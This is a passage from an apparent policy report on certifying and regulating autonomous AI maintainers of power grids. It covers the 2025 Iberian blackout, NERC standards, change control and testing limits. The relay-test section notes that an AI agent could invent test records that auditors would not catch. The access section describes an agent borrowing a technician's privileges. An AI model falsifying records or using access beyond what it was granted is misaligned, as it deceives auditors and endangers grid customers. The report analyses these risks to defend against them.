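Mainland Spain and Portugal had to make such a restart on 28 April 2025. Their grids collapsed in less than 90 seconds and more than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Voltage in Spain rose too high, causing generators to disconnect, which pushed the voltage higher still. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, found no single root cause and lists three groups of disconnections that removed about 2,000 megawatts in 20 seconds.

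Hydroelectric plants and support from France and Morocco helped operators rebuild the grid (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025). The table combines times from a May 2025 ENTSO-E notice with later ones from Power Peak Digest and Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025).

| Local time | Event | Time since the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| 12:44 | First line from France live again | 11 minutes |
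| 13:04 | Connection from Morocco live again | 31 minutes |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands running in Spain | About 3 hours |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants running, after failed attempts | About 3.6 and 4.9 hours |
| 18:36 | First line between Spain and Portugal live again | About 6 hours |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid restored | About 12 hours |
| 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid restored | About 15.5 hours |
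| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand restored | About 18.5 hours |

The investigators considered this a rapid recovery, according to The Portugal News (2026). But Spain had neighbours whose grids were still running and many hydroelectric plants, advantages that not every country has. Even with them, some plants that should have started by themselves failed to, as heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* notes, and certain lines tripped repeatedly.

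Public communications got worse as the day went on. Internet traffic in Portugal immediately fell by about half and was roughly 90% below normal within five hours, according to the internet company Cloudflare. Much of the drop came from homes and offices without power, but mobile-phone masts were also running out of battery. An autonomous maintainer that connected to its model over the public network might have lost contact that afternoon, when most of Portugal's power had yet to be restored.

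The collapse is a good argument for automation. Spain had shunt reactors, coils that lower the voltage, but staff switched them manually. At 12:32 they had connected about 58% of the reactors' capacity, and ENTSO-E found that they had no time to connect the rest. No control-room team can be expected to handle a collapse that takes 90 seconds. But a simple device that connects a reactor whenever the local voltage gets too high doesn't need a learned model or a network connection.

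Fixed rules also have limits. Spain and Portugal both had automatic schemes that disconnect customers when generation is too low. The schemes activated but couldn't stop the collapse, because disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage, which was already too high.

### AI needs the grid too

In their December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues argue that AI is becoming essential to managing the grid, while itself depending on electricity, water and telecommunications. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene in real time or reverse course. They compare the situation to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and they want safeguards in place before changes become too costly or impractical.

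Mutual dependence, which grids and telephone networks already have, is dangerous when the backup on one side runs out before the other side is repaired. If a region takes 16 hours to restore and the AI service can run and communicate for 48 hours on backup, the service will be available throughout. If its communications last only six hours and the crews can't finish without the service, the restoration may stall.

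Data centres are also becoming a large part of the demand that operators must manage. Utility Dive reports that Goldman Sachs expects those in the United States to need 66 gigawatts in 2027, up from 31 in 2025, and their share of summer peak demand to rise from 4.1% to 8.5%. One California utility, Silicon Valley Power, requires full control of a data centre's breaker in exchange for a faster connection and more capacity. In a shortage, a utility with that control might disconnect the data centre running the model that maintains the utility's own systems, unless someone had checked where the model was running.

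A gentler method would be to reduce the data centre's less urgent work. In a British test, software cut an AI data centre's demand by more than a third in under a minute while protecting critical computing. A utility could ask for its maintainer's model to be treated as critical.

Pendleton and colleagues also worry that investment in AI is concentrated in a handful of private companies. Utilities have long bought relays from a small number of manufacturers, but a relay keeps working if its maker goes out of business. A model that a utility rents online can stop working if the supplier has an outage, retires that version or closes the utility's account, even if nothing is wrong with the grid.

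In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for stress tests of the infrastructure behind AI, so that the failure of one component doesn't spread. A utility could begin by cutting the link to its AI supplier on a quiet day and seeing what stops working.

### What refusing automation costs

A utility that rejects automation may also lack skilled people. In advanced economies, 2.4 energy workers are nearing retirement for every one under 25, according to the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Employment 2025*. More than half of the roughly 700 companies, unions and training institutes in the agency's survey reported critical hiring bottlenecks. A utility that can't hire will inspect its lines less often, and missed hazards can cause outages, as when power lines touched overgrown trees in Ohio and helped cause the 2003 blackout. Its crews will also keep doing dangerous jobs that robots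 could take over.

Suppose a utility has enough maintenance work for 100 crews but can staff only 80. Without machines, a fifth of the work goes undone every year. If machines take over 30% of the total work, the rest needs only 70 crews, so the utility can clear its backlog and still have ten crews' worth of time for drills. Automation then makes people better able to run and restore the system without the machines. It threatens that ability if the utility instead cuts to 70 crews to save money and keeps cutting as the machines improve.

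The worker shortage therefore strongly supports automating repetitive and dangerous jobs, but it does little to justify letting restoration skills lapse. A utility with few people who can restart the grid should train more.

### Keeping a fallback

The number of crews largely determines how fast people can restore a grid manually. Suppose an attack forces a utility to send a crew to each of its 1,000 substations, and each visit takes two hours including the drive. Working continuously, 100 crews would finish in 20 hours, while 25 would need 80. By then many substation batteries will be flat, which makes the breakers harder to operate. In an ordinary year, the smaller workforce might look just as good because autonomous systems would be doing the rest of the work.

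Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is unrealistic. Since no simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, the training should teach general strategies as well as set responses. A utility could similarly reserve one in ten routine maintenance jobs for people. In the relay example, each of the five technicians would then get 19 routine faults a year on top of the ten difficult ones. If the utility chose those jobs at random, it could also compare human and machine error rates fairly.

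Backup equipment also needs testing. According to Digital Substation, the final report on the Iberian blackout calls for black-start tests every three years, or after significant changes to a plant's voltage controls or protection. If a plant develops a hidden fault about once in 15 years and only a test reveals it, the plant would be unable to start about 9% of the time with tests every three years, and about 3% of the time with annual tests.

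Crews also need drawings, relay settings and switching programs on paper or on a computer that stays offline. Someone has to check these against the equipment from time to time, because an outdated drawing can lead a crew to the wrong breaker. Local controls, such as a handle or panel that works a breaker at the substation, are probably cheaper to keep than to reinstall.

Some evidence suggests that these measures work. In Ukraine in 2015, crews restored power within hours, partly because they could still close breakers manually. In Spain and Portugal, operators restarted both national grids in less than a day. But those crews and operators were used to running the equipment themselves, so neither case is good evidence about a utility that has left its routine work to machines for ten years.

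A utility that relies on an autonomous maintenance system could test whether its staff can still run and restore the network without it. It could switch the system off in one district for a week each year, in mild weather, and time the staff's ordinary repairs and a practice restoration. If those times grew from year to year, the utility would know that its staff were becoming less able to take over, even if customers had not yet noticed a difference.

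## What reliability standards require of whoever does the maintenance

North American utilities have to prove that they test their relays, cut back trees and train people for a blackout. An autonomous system can meet most of the rules about equipment, because they set a deadline or a result and don't specify who does the work. But it can't meet some of the rules about people, and others stop applying once it replaces the person they cover.

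### Who writes, approves and enforces the standards

The 2003 blackout prompted Congress to make reliability standards mandatory in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC's) *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) describes the resulting division of work. NERC writes the standards, and FERC approves them for the United States. FERC can reject a draft or order NERC to cover a subject, but it can't write the text. Regional bodies such as ReliabilityFirst and WECC do most of the auditing, and penalties for a utility can exceed $1.5 million per violation per day. Canadian provinces adopt the standards separately, so British Columbia has its own edition of the relay maintenance standard, NERC's *Standard PRC-005-6*, with its own starting dates.

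The standards mostly cover equipment connected at 100 kilovolts or more. The Chinese live-line repairs described earlier were at 10 kilovolts, so state regulators would usually oversee similar work in the United States. New York, for example, has ordered utilities to list every use of AI. The order names 12 electric, gas and water utilities, according to *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*, a post by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities on these rules.

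NERC's standards bind the owners and operators of the grid, not their suppliers. A utility may hire a contractor to test its relays, but it remains responsible for the result, so the utility pays the penalty if a robot maker's model skips a test.

### Relay tests

The most relevant standard for a maintainer is PRC-005. NERC's *Reliability Standard PRC-005-6* requires owners to run a maintenance programme so that protection systems "are kept in working order". This version is still in use, and MRO, which enforces the standards in much of the central United States, issued guidance on it in May 2026. The standard sets a maximum interval for each kind of check, and some of the main ones are below.

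| Equipment | What the owner must check | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Relay that does not monitor itself | Settings or calibration, inputs and outputs | 6 years |
| Digital relay that monitors itself and reports faults | A shorter list | 12 years |
| Breaker's trip coil, the magnet that releases it | That it can open the breaker | 6 years |
| Unmonitored wiring from relay to breaker | Every path a trip signal can take | 12 years |
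| Common type of substation battery | Voltage and fluid level | 4 months |

PRC-005 doesn't specify who must carry out these checks or what qualifications they need, so it doesn't rule out an autonomous maintainer. Such a system might even comply better than people do, because software is good at tracking a different due date for each of 3,000 relays. Perez (2024), in *NSRF PRC-005-6 R3*, a presentation for the Texas regional body, lists PRC-005-6 among the operations and planning standards with the most violations discovered.

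But compliance is weaker evidence that relays work than it appears. Owners usually prove they did the work with dated records, such as checklists and work orders. An agent that invents a relay test creates the same kind of records, and an auditor who reads them will find nothing wrong. Retesting relays would work better, but only with a large sample. If 0.8% of the records were false, the rate at which the least dishonest model in Gray Swan's tests cheated, an auditor who retested 30 relays chosen at random would have only about a 21% chance of picking even one with a false record.

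PRC-005 also requires periodic checks and lets the owner decide what to test after a repair. In the hypothetical substation, where a crew left a test switch open, the utility could comply with PRC-005 and still not find the mistake until the next scheduled check of the trip wiring, up to 12 years later.

Owners can choose longer maintenance intervals for a group of at least 60 similar components if they find problems in no more than 4% of those they maintain. They must still check at least 5% of the group each year. This is a sensible way to avoid needless work, which itself introduces faults, but it depends on the inspector finding the problems that exist. A maintainer that missed half the defects would halve the reported problem rate, and the utility could then inspect the group less often. NERC's count of problems also excludes misoperations caused by software errors or wrong settings,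 which are among the mistakes an autonomous maintainer could most easily copy to every relay in the group.

### Tree inspections

FAC-003 covers trees near lines of 200 kilovolts or more, and near some important lines below that. Owners must inspect each line at least once a calendar year, with no more than 18 months between inspections, and complete the cutting they planned. They must also keep a minimum gap between tree and wire, which is about 4.3 feet (1.3 metres) for a 345-kilovolt line at sea level.

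A drone fits this standard well because NERC does not require a person to look at the trees. An owner that lets a branch into the gap breaks the rule whether a person or a drone missed it. The owner must keep the gap clear across the line's rated operating conditions, including heavy loads that make the wire sag. A drone that measures an ample distance on a cool morning therefore has to calculate where the wire would hang on a hot afternoon, and an error in that calculation could repeat along every line.

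The owner must tell the control room without intentional delay once it has confirmed that a tree is likely to cause a fault at any moment, but this requirement is harder to apply when software finds the tree. If the software flags a tree at 2 a.m. and an engineer opens the picture three days later, it isn't obvious when the owner confirmed the danger. A cautious utility would send urgent flags straight to the control room and accept some false alarms.

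### Control-room operators

PER-003 requires the people who operate the high-voltage grid in real time to hold a NERC certificate, which they earn by passing an exam. NERC's glossary defines a system operator as "an individual" at a control centre, so an AI system can't fill the post even if it could pass the exam.

PER-003's certification requirement covers only control room operators. Relay technicians, line crews and the switchmen who carry out an operator's instructions don't need a NERC certificate, so a machine could take over their work without violating the standard. A certified person would still direct the switching, which is a useful safeguard as long as that person has time to think about each request. But even an operator who understands the grid well enough to be certified might not be able to properly examine 200 requests from a fleet of automated maintainers in one shift.

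Outage planning is a clearer example of a maintainer falling outside a rule. A related standard, PER-005, requires utilities to train staff who coordinate current-day or next-day outages on how their work affects the grid's reliability. If an agent coordinates the outages, there may be nobody to train, and PER-005 contains no equivalent test for the agent.

### Restoration

EOP-005 requires grid operators to keep an approved plan for a black start. They must verify the plan by simulation, testing or analysis of real events at least every five years, and test the power stations it relies on at least every three years. They must also train their control-room operators in restoration every year.

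The requirement for field staff is much lighter. Those whose part in a restoration includes switching tasks outside their normal work must receive at least two hours of training every two years. That may be plenty for crews who switch equipment every week and need to learn only the few tasks that differ. If machines took over the routine switching, much more of a restoration would be outside the crews' normal work. More staff would then need the training, but the minimum would still be two hours, which seems far too little for someone who hasn't opened a breaker by hand in years.

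A utility could write a restoration plan that depends on an AI service. EOP-005 does not specifically require the utility to simulate losing the service's supplier or the public network. A good engineer would probably simulate such a failure anyway, but the regional coordinator that approves the plan should ask whether this was done.

### Background checks and access

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover the cybersecurity of computers whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes, and sort these systems into high, medium and low impact. *CIP-004-7* deals with the risk "from individuals accessing BES Cyber Systems", the standard's name for those computers. Its main duties apply to high-impact systems and many medium-impact ones, and some fit a software agent much better than others.

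| Duty | What the utility does for a technician | What it could do for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Trains them before granting access, then every 15 months | Test the agent, though the standard asks for no such test |
| Background check | Confirms identity and checks seven years of criminal history | Nothing comparable |
| Authorisation | Grants access by need and reviews the list every quarter | The same, if each agent has its own account |
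| Removal | Ends remote and unescorted access within 24 hours of dismissal | Unclear, because no event clearly corresponds to dismissal |

The background check does not work for a model, because a model has no criminal record and a clean record is little evidence about a copy created yesterday. The requirement to remove access after a dismissal is easier to adapt. A utility could treat the retirement of a model version, or a serious failure in testing, as a dismissal and cancel every account that version uses.

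A utility may avoid these problems by letting an agent act through a technician's account. The technician has passed the check and finished the training, so the records look complete, but the agent making the decisions has done neither. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* suggests that utilities ask where an agent can inherit a person's privileges or raise its own, which is a good place to start.

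NERC's CIP standards require utilities to check technicians for trustworthiness and the laptops they plug into relays for malware. The standards call a device that connects for 30 days or less a "transient cyber asset", and utilities must protect it against malicious code and limit who uses it, where and for what. A robot that connects to a relay and decides what to change would do the work of both the technician and the laptop, but it would most naturally be treated like the laptop. The utility would then have to check it for malware, but no rule would require anyone to check whether its decisions are sound.

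Permanently connected software that controls breakers would probably count as a covered system itself. It would then need monitoring, access controls and protection against intruders. These measures help against the attacks described earlier, but they do much less to protect the grid from an uncompromised system that makes a bad decision.

Some people have proposed rewriting CIP-004 so that an AI agent could qualify like a person who has passed the checks. A February 2026 post on Energy Central argues against ever doing so, because nobody can definitively audit a language model or be sure that a fault in it won't return in a slightly different form. It concludes that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the high-voltage grid.

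The objection to the rewrite is convincing, because a background check on a model would be an empty formality, but its conclusion goes too far. Nobody can definitively audit a technician either, and utilities manage that risk with second signatures, limited access and independent tests. The stronger reason for caution is that a model's bad judgement may affect every substation at once.

The next version of the rule won't settle this. NERC has asked FERC to retire CIP-004-7 and several other CIP standards as part of a revision to accommodate virtual machines. The purpose of CIP-004-7's successor, *CIP-004-8*, is still to manage access by "individuals".

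An agent also needs documents, and CIP-004 requires utilities to control access to sensitive information about covered systems. Barber (2026), in *Access Management for BES Cyber System Information*, explains that this requirement excludes isolated technical details, such as a single device's name or network address. The exclusion is reasonable for people, who rarely collect thousands of such details. But a maintenance agent might gather them from years of work orders in an afternoon and combine these unprotected details into a map of the network. Utilities would benefit from protecting the information an agent compiles as well as the documents it reads.

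### FERC's 2026 audits

On 13 October 2026, FERC published the lessons its staff had drawn from that year's CIP audits. One lesson concerned AI tools, which the auditors found increasingly embedded in networks subject to the CIP standards, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. Utilities generally had the tools under control but differed in how they handled the tools' access to systems and information.

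This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about autonomous maintainers. FERC calls these products "super intelligence" tools, but its examples are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*. An office assistant that summarises a relay manual needs much less access than an agent that changes the relay's settings. The audits, which FERC does not make public, also covered only "several" companies. FERC staff tied the lesson to the existing access rules in CIP-004 and created no new standard.

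The same report also describes two cases in which a parent company or shared contractor controlled power stations for several operators from one control centre. Each operator rated its own systems as low impact, and nobody had rated the combination. This lesson may matter more for maintainers, even though it isn't about AI. Suppose four operators each have 450 megawatts of generation. A control centre for any one of them would fall below the 1,500-megawatt threshold for medium impact, but a contractor that controls all four could switch off 1,800 megawatts.

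A company that supplied one maintenance service to many utilities could create the same problem on a larger scale. Each utility might see an agent with access to a few small substations, while the supplier had access to hundreds. The rules might not cover this even if everyone applied them carefully, because NERC's glossary has long defined a control centre as a facility that hosts operating personnel. A service with no operators might not count as one.

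In March 2026, FERC approved CIP-003-11, which tightened the rules for low-impact systems to reduce the risk that attackers compromise them (final rule, Federal Register, 2026). The standard helps against attackers who move through many small sites, but it doesn't require anyone to assess the combined effect one legitimate maintainer could have across those sites.

### When the supplier changes the model

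CIP-010 requires utilities to record a baseline for each high- or medium-impact system and to authorise any change from it. The baseline lists the operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source software, custom software, open network ports and security patches. For high-impact systems, the utility must also test changes in advance where possible and look for unauthorised ones at least every 35 days.

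This works well for conventional software because its behaviour seldom changes unless something on the list does. A learned system, however, can behave differently while every item stays the same. Ampyx Cyber points out in a post on change management that a supplier can update a model without changing any part of the CIP-010 baseline. The table applies NERC's list to some likely changes.

| Change | Would it alter the baseline? |
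|---|---|
| New version of a program installed at the substation | Yes |
| Security patch | Yes |
| Newly opened network port | Yes |
| Supplier replaces the model it hosts, under the same product name | No |
| Someone edits the model's written instructions or its alarm threshold | Probably not |
| An approved tool gains access to another set of documents | Only if this needs new software or a new port |
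| The utility removes a step where a person approves the action | No |

In the earlier example, an inspection model missed 2.5 of the 50 defects in 10,000 components. Suppose the supplier hosts that model, and an update improves it on most pictures but cuts the share of defects it finds on the utility's equipment from 95% to 85%. It now misses 7.5 defects. No item in the baseline has changed, so the utility's 35-day check shows no problem. The utility may not learn of the drop until parts begin to fail.

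Testing the model on stored photographs of known defects would expose the change much sooner. In a weekly test of 200 photographs, the utility would expect about 10 misses before the update and 30 after it, an increase too large to be due to chance. The utility could also add the model's version, instructions and thresholds to its own baseline, because utilities may record more than CIP-010 requires. Ampyx Cyber recommends keeping the version date, test results and the decision on whether to return to the previous version.

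For a hosted model, the utility would need a contract that lets it stay on a fixed version until it has finished testing. As with staggered updates, the contract should also let the supplier correct a dangerous fault after only a short test.

Even if its version never changes, a model may begin to miss defects when the utility buys an unfamiliar type of insulator. Neither change control nor testing on the old photographs will reveal this, so the utility should add photographs of each new type of equipment to the test set and test the model again.

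### Buying from suppliers

CIP-013 requires utilities to plan for cybersecurity risks when they buy high- and medium-impact systems. The plan must cover how suppliers report security incidents and known vulnerabilities, how the utility verifies that software is genuine and unaltered, and how it controls suppliers' remote access.

These rules apply to a maintainer as a purchased product, but they cover only some of its possible faults. A genuine, unaltered model may still consistently miss cracked insulators. Suppliers must disclose vulnerabilities, but they may not regard poor performance on polymer insulators as a security problem and so may not report it.

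FERC Order No. 912, which took effect in November 2025, directs NERC to address gaps in the supply-chain standards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *September FERC Orders Reshape Bulk Power System Reliability* (2025). The law firm describes concerns about counterfeit code and malicious software hidden in hardware. NERC could address both of these real threats and still leave utilities with no right to know when a supplier's model has begun to perform worse.

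### The multi-agency principles

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies comes closer to what an autonomous maintainer needs. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff in how it works.
2. Consider whether AI is the right tool for the job, and what it means for data, suppliers and existing equipment.
3. Establish governance, with clear responsibilities and thorough testing.
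4. Build in oversight and failsafes.

The agencies' advice on suppliers goes well beyond the duties in CIP-013. They advise utilities to demand details of the AI in each product and to keep the ability to turn the AI features on and off. They also want suppliers to disclose any sign that an AI system can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, which would cover the polymer insulators.

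The agencies hold that people are ultimately responsible for functional safety. If a system only makes recommendations, they suggest putting these through the utility's existing process for approving changes. They advise more caution with systems that control equipment directly, because a problem can grow before operators know about it. Where AI rewrites control logic, they propose using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to bring in a person at defined points. This is more practical than asking someone to approve everything, but it works only if the problem crosses a threshold, and a wrong relay setting may not do so until there is a fault.

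As a failsafe, the agencies advise operators to set a performance level below which they return to conventional equipment. Operators should also add failure of the AI system, including how to bypass or replace it, to their existing emergency procedures. Logs should identify the AI system separately from any ordinary user or machine, which would rule out using a technician's account. The agencies also tell operators to compare false alarms with how often real faults occur.

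The guidance states that all actions under it are voluntary. The agencies also note that current international AI standards are mostly designed for office computing. A utility could still reasonably follow the advice, because it will be held accountable for whatever its maintainer does.

### How quickly NERC's rules change

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations dealt mainly with tools that assist control-room staff. Like the multi-agency principles, it created no obligations.

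The NERC rules that the press calls AI standards cover AI as a customer of the grid, not as its maintainer. *NERC advances AI, crypto reliability standards* (Utility Dive, 2026) reports that the rules, written for AI data centres and cryptocurrency mines, moved closer to adoption in October 2026. NERC's board and regulators still had to approve them. The rules respond to events such as the sudden loss of demand in July 2024. As drafted, they apply to computing sites that draw 50 megawatts or more and connect at 100 kilovolts or above, so they would not cover a model that maintains the grid from a small server.

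CIP-015, which FERC approved in June 2025, is a more useful development for maintainers. It requires utilities to monitor traffic inside their protected networks, and FERC also ordered NERC to extend this to some access-control systems outside them, according to MRO (2026). This monitoring works the same way whether a person or an agent sends a command. If someone compared the traffic with work orders, it could show that a maintainer had contacted 300 relays on a day when it had orders for two. Utilities don't have to comply until 2028 at the earliest.

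Reliability standards typically take years to change. The project that produced the new rules for virtual machines began in 2016, and FERC approved them in March 2026, long after other industries had adopted the technology. For solar farms, wind farms and batteries, FERC ordered new standards in 2023 and wants them in force "well in advance of 2030", as MRO notes. The slow process has some advantages. It gives utilities, which know what their equipment can do, time to vote on drafts, and it reduces the risk of a bad rule causing failures across the continent. But an AI model may be obsolete within a year, so a standard that names particular techniques would probably be out of date before it took effect. NERC would do better to require results, such as a measured rate of missed defects, and let the method change.

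### Europe and nuclear power

The European Union's System Operation Guideline, a binding regulation from 2017, has a similar split between people and equipment. Transmission operators must train and certify the employees who run the grid in real time, a requirement written for a human workforce, much like PER-003. The rules on outages are easier to apply to a machine. Operators exchange their outage plans up to a year ahead and check whether any combination would push the grid past its limits. If two agents at neighbouring companies requested outages that were safe separately but dangerous together, this check should catch them, provided both requests were in the plan.

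The maintenance rule for American nuclear power stations is based more directly on results than PRC-005 is. Since 1996, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required operators either to monitor important equipment against performance goals or to show that preventive maintenance keeps it working. They must review the programme at least every two years. Repeated pump failures would soon draw attention, even if the maintainer's paperwork were perfect. This approach works better for common failures than for rare ones, because a relay that has not had to act in ten years provides very little performance data.

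Before starting maintenance, nuclear operators must also assess and manage the risk it adds. An autonomous maintainer could calculate that risk. A similar requirement for every grid repair would help prevent two crews from taking the same spare capacity out of service.

A nuclear quality rule requires "individuals other than those who performed the activity" to inspect safety-related work. Utilities could apply the same practice to maintenance done by autonomous systems without waiting for NERC to require it. They would have to decide whether a second model counts as another individual, though a copy of the first model should not count.

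## Whether existing regimes can certify an autonomous maintainer

Certification is meant to establish in advance that whoever does a repair is fit to do it, while an independent inspection can catch bad work afterward. Regulators could already certify autonomous maintainers for some narrow, supervised jobs, but no existing regime has a sound method for certifying a general-purpose model that operates breakers and changes relay settings alone. Showing that such a model is safe enough would take far more testing than its supplier could finish before the next update.

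### What a certificate can cover

Aviation regulators approve the design of an aircraft, approve the companies that design and build it, and license its pilots. In some other industries, including offshore oil and nuclear power in Britain, companies must write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A regulator could apply any of these four methods to an autonomous maintainer.

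A product certificate covers one design and every identical copy of it, which suits software that stays the same. For a learned system, the certificate would have to specify the model's parameters, its written instructions, its alarm thresholds and the tools it can use, and would lapse when any of these changed. A regulator could approve some changes in advance, such as retraining on new photographs followed by a fixed set of tests. The EU AI Act already exempts changes from a new assessment if the supplier described them in the first one. A system that keeps learning at each site is much harder to certify as a product, because 1,000 substations would soon have 1,000 different versions.

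Certifying the maker's process means checking how a company designs, tests and corrects its products. The certificate remains valid when a product changes, which makes it attractive for AI models that change every few months. But *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that a good record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a method has produced *n* products and all of them met their targets, someone with no other information should estimate the probability that the next one will meet its target as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. This estimate also assumes that the products are alike, which is generous for AI models because their makers often change the training method between versions.

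A licence certifies the operator, such as a pilot who passes exams, shows skill in a simulator and returns for regular checks. An autonomous maintainer would need an exam built from unpublished cases, because it may have trained on published ones, and each new version would have to retake it. Examiners can judge a pilot on a small sample of situations because they know roughly how people who pass will behave in others. They have much less basis for predicting how a model will behave, since it may handle a rare relay fault correctly and then fail at something a trainee would find easy. However, they can test a model on 100,000 questions, far more than any pilot could answer.

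A safety case covers one use in one setting, so it can account for the local grid, the weather limits and the people on hand. It also requires the most work from the utility. Each model update would reopen every part of the argument that relied on the old version, and someone at the utility would have to be responsible for noticing when that happens.

### How much testing can show

All four methods rely partly on test results, and the number of tests limits what these can prove. Suppose a maintainer completes *n* jobs without a failure. If its failure rate is *p* and the jobs are independent, the chance of this record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which for small *p* is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

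Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 jobs without a failure. One robot doing ten jobs a day would need about eight years, and 100 robots would need about a month. If one job failed, the total would rise to about 47,000.

Standards for safety equipment often require much lower rates. IEC 61508, the main functional safety standard, has four safety integrity levels. For a safety function in continuous use, the strictest level requires fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. The table shows how much failure-free operation is needed to demonstrate each level. The last column assumes that 8,500 machines, the number of robots State Grid plans to buy, run continuously.

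| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Time for one machine | Time for 8,500 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 34 years | 1.5 days |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 340 years | 15 days |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years | 5 months |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years | 4 years |

The fleet figures look manageable because they assume that failures are independent, which is unlikely for copies of one model, and that the software never changes. If the supplier released a new version every month, the fleet would collect about 6.2 million hours on each one, enough to show a failure rate below about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which meets level 2. Even after decades of operation, the fleet could not show a lower rate for its current version unless the regulator gave some credit for the record of earlier versions.

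There is good reason to be strict about that credit. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a correction can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. It seems that the only way to gain confidence in a correction is to run the corrected software for a long time without a failure.

They also explain the limit of testing more intuitively. If a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it, it has an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. An observer who can test for only a thousand hours, but wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of running for a million, must have believed nearly that before testing began.

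Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve this problem. The bugs that cause frequent failures appear early, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In data that Littlewood and Strigini cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA used the debugging records of six programs to estimate how long debugging would take to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Even if each program kept improving at the same pace, they estimated it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

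Butler and Finelli found an exception that is important for maintenance. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, but some systems receive inputs only occasionally, so testers can feed them cases much faster than they would arrive in use. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million.

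Much of a maintainer's work consists of occasional decisions, which can be tested much faster than they arise in service. An agent that approves work orders could go through 300,000 stored cases in three and a half days at one second each, and a perfect score would show an error rate below 1 in 100,000. The cases are hard to obtain, though. Someone has to establish the right answer to each one, which Butler and Finelli expected would often take longer than running the test. The cases also have to resemble future work, and pictures of rare defects are scarce. Tests of a robot that tightens bolts can't be sped up nearly as much, because the robot can't tighten them a thousand times faster.

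Extreme reliability may also be the wrong target. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk. If human crews introduce a fault in one repair in 200, as in the earlier example, 600 repairs without a fault would be enough to show that a robot introduces faults no more often. For most maintenance, this is a much more reasonable test than level 4. It also needs a separate limit on failures that hit many sites at once, because 600 clean repairs are weak evidence about those.

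### What IEC 61508 offers

Because testing can't establish the lowest failure rates, certifiers who apply IEC 61508 rely heavily on how engineers developed the software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends statistical testing, most strongly for checking level 4 software, but states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to show this way. The rest of the evidence comes from written specifications, reviews, disciplined coding and tests that exercise each part of the program.

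Much of the evidence used to certify conventional software doesn't exist for a learned model. A reviewer can trace a conventional relay's trip rule from the specification to the code that implements it, but an inspection model has no equivalent lines of code for recognising a cracked insulator. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 covers AI only briefly. It marks the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. This gives certifiers no method for approving machine learning, though it doesn't ban it in general.

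ISO and IEC addressed the gap in a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It sorts AI by its role, from making decisions inside a safety function to having no effect on safety, and sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. The second needs extra methods to cover what those standards can't. No known set of methods is sufficient for the third. A small image classifier that looks at one type of insulator through one type of camera could plausibly belong in the second class. A large language model that reads work orders and decides what to switch off probably belongs in the third. The report gives guidance rather than requirements, so a company can't be certified as complying with it. ISO and IEC followed it with work on a fuller specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

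IEC 61508 already offers a more practical route. Engineers may treat a machine's main control system as unproven and rely on separate protection for safety, provided they don't claim that the control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours. If a maintainer issues a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, and an independent limiter fails to stop one such command in 1,000, a dangerous command would get through about once in 10 million hours. The limiter can be small, conventional software, so a certifier can examine it thoroughly.

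Engineers have previously enclosed a complex controller in a simpler logic device that they could test fully. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing that grew out of a supplier working group at the International Society of Automation, describes how they did this for certain extremely high-impact systems when software for nuclear safety upgrades in the 1990s became too large for formal methods. These methods prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, and some engineers put their practical limit at about 20,000 lines of code.

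A limiter can only enforce rules that engineers know how to write. It can stop the system from opening a third breaker within an hour or closing one while an earthing connection is in place. It can't detect a cracked insulator, so it doesn't protect against missed defects.

### Where control-system suppliers draw the line

The same briefing proposes a rule for which kinds of AI may act alone. Its participants included people from ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric, NERC and Idaho National Laboratory.

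| Importance of the controlled system | Conventional machine learning | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Highest, such as high-impact grid controls | May act alone | Advises, and a person decides |
| Middle | May act alone | Advises, and a person decides |
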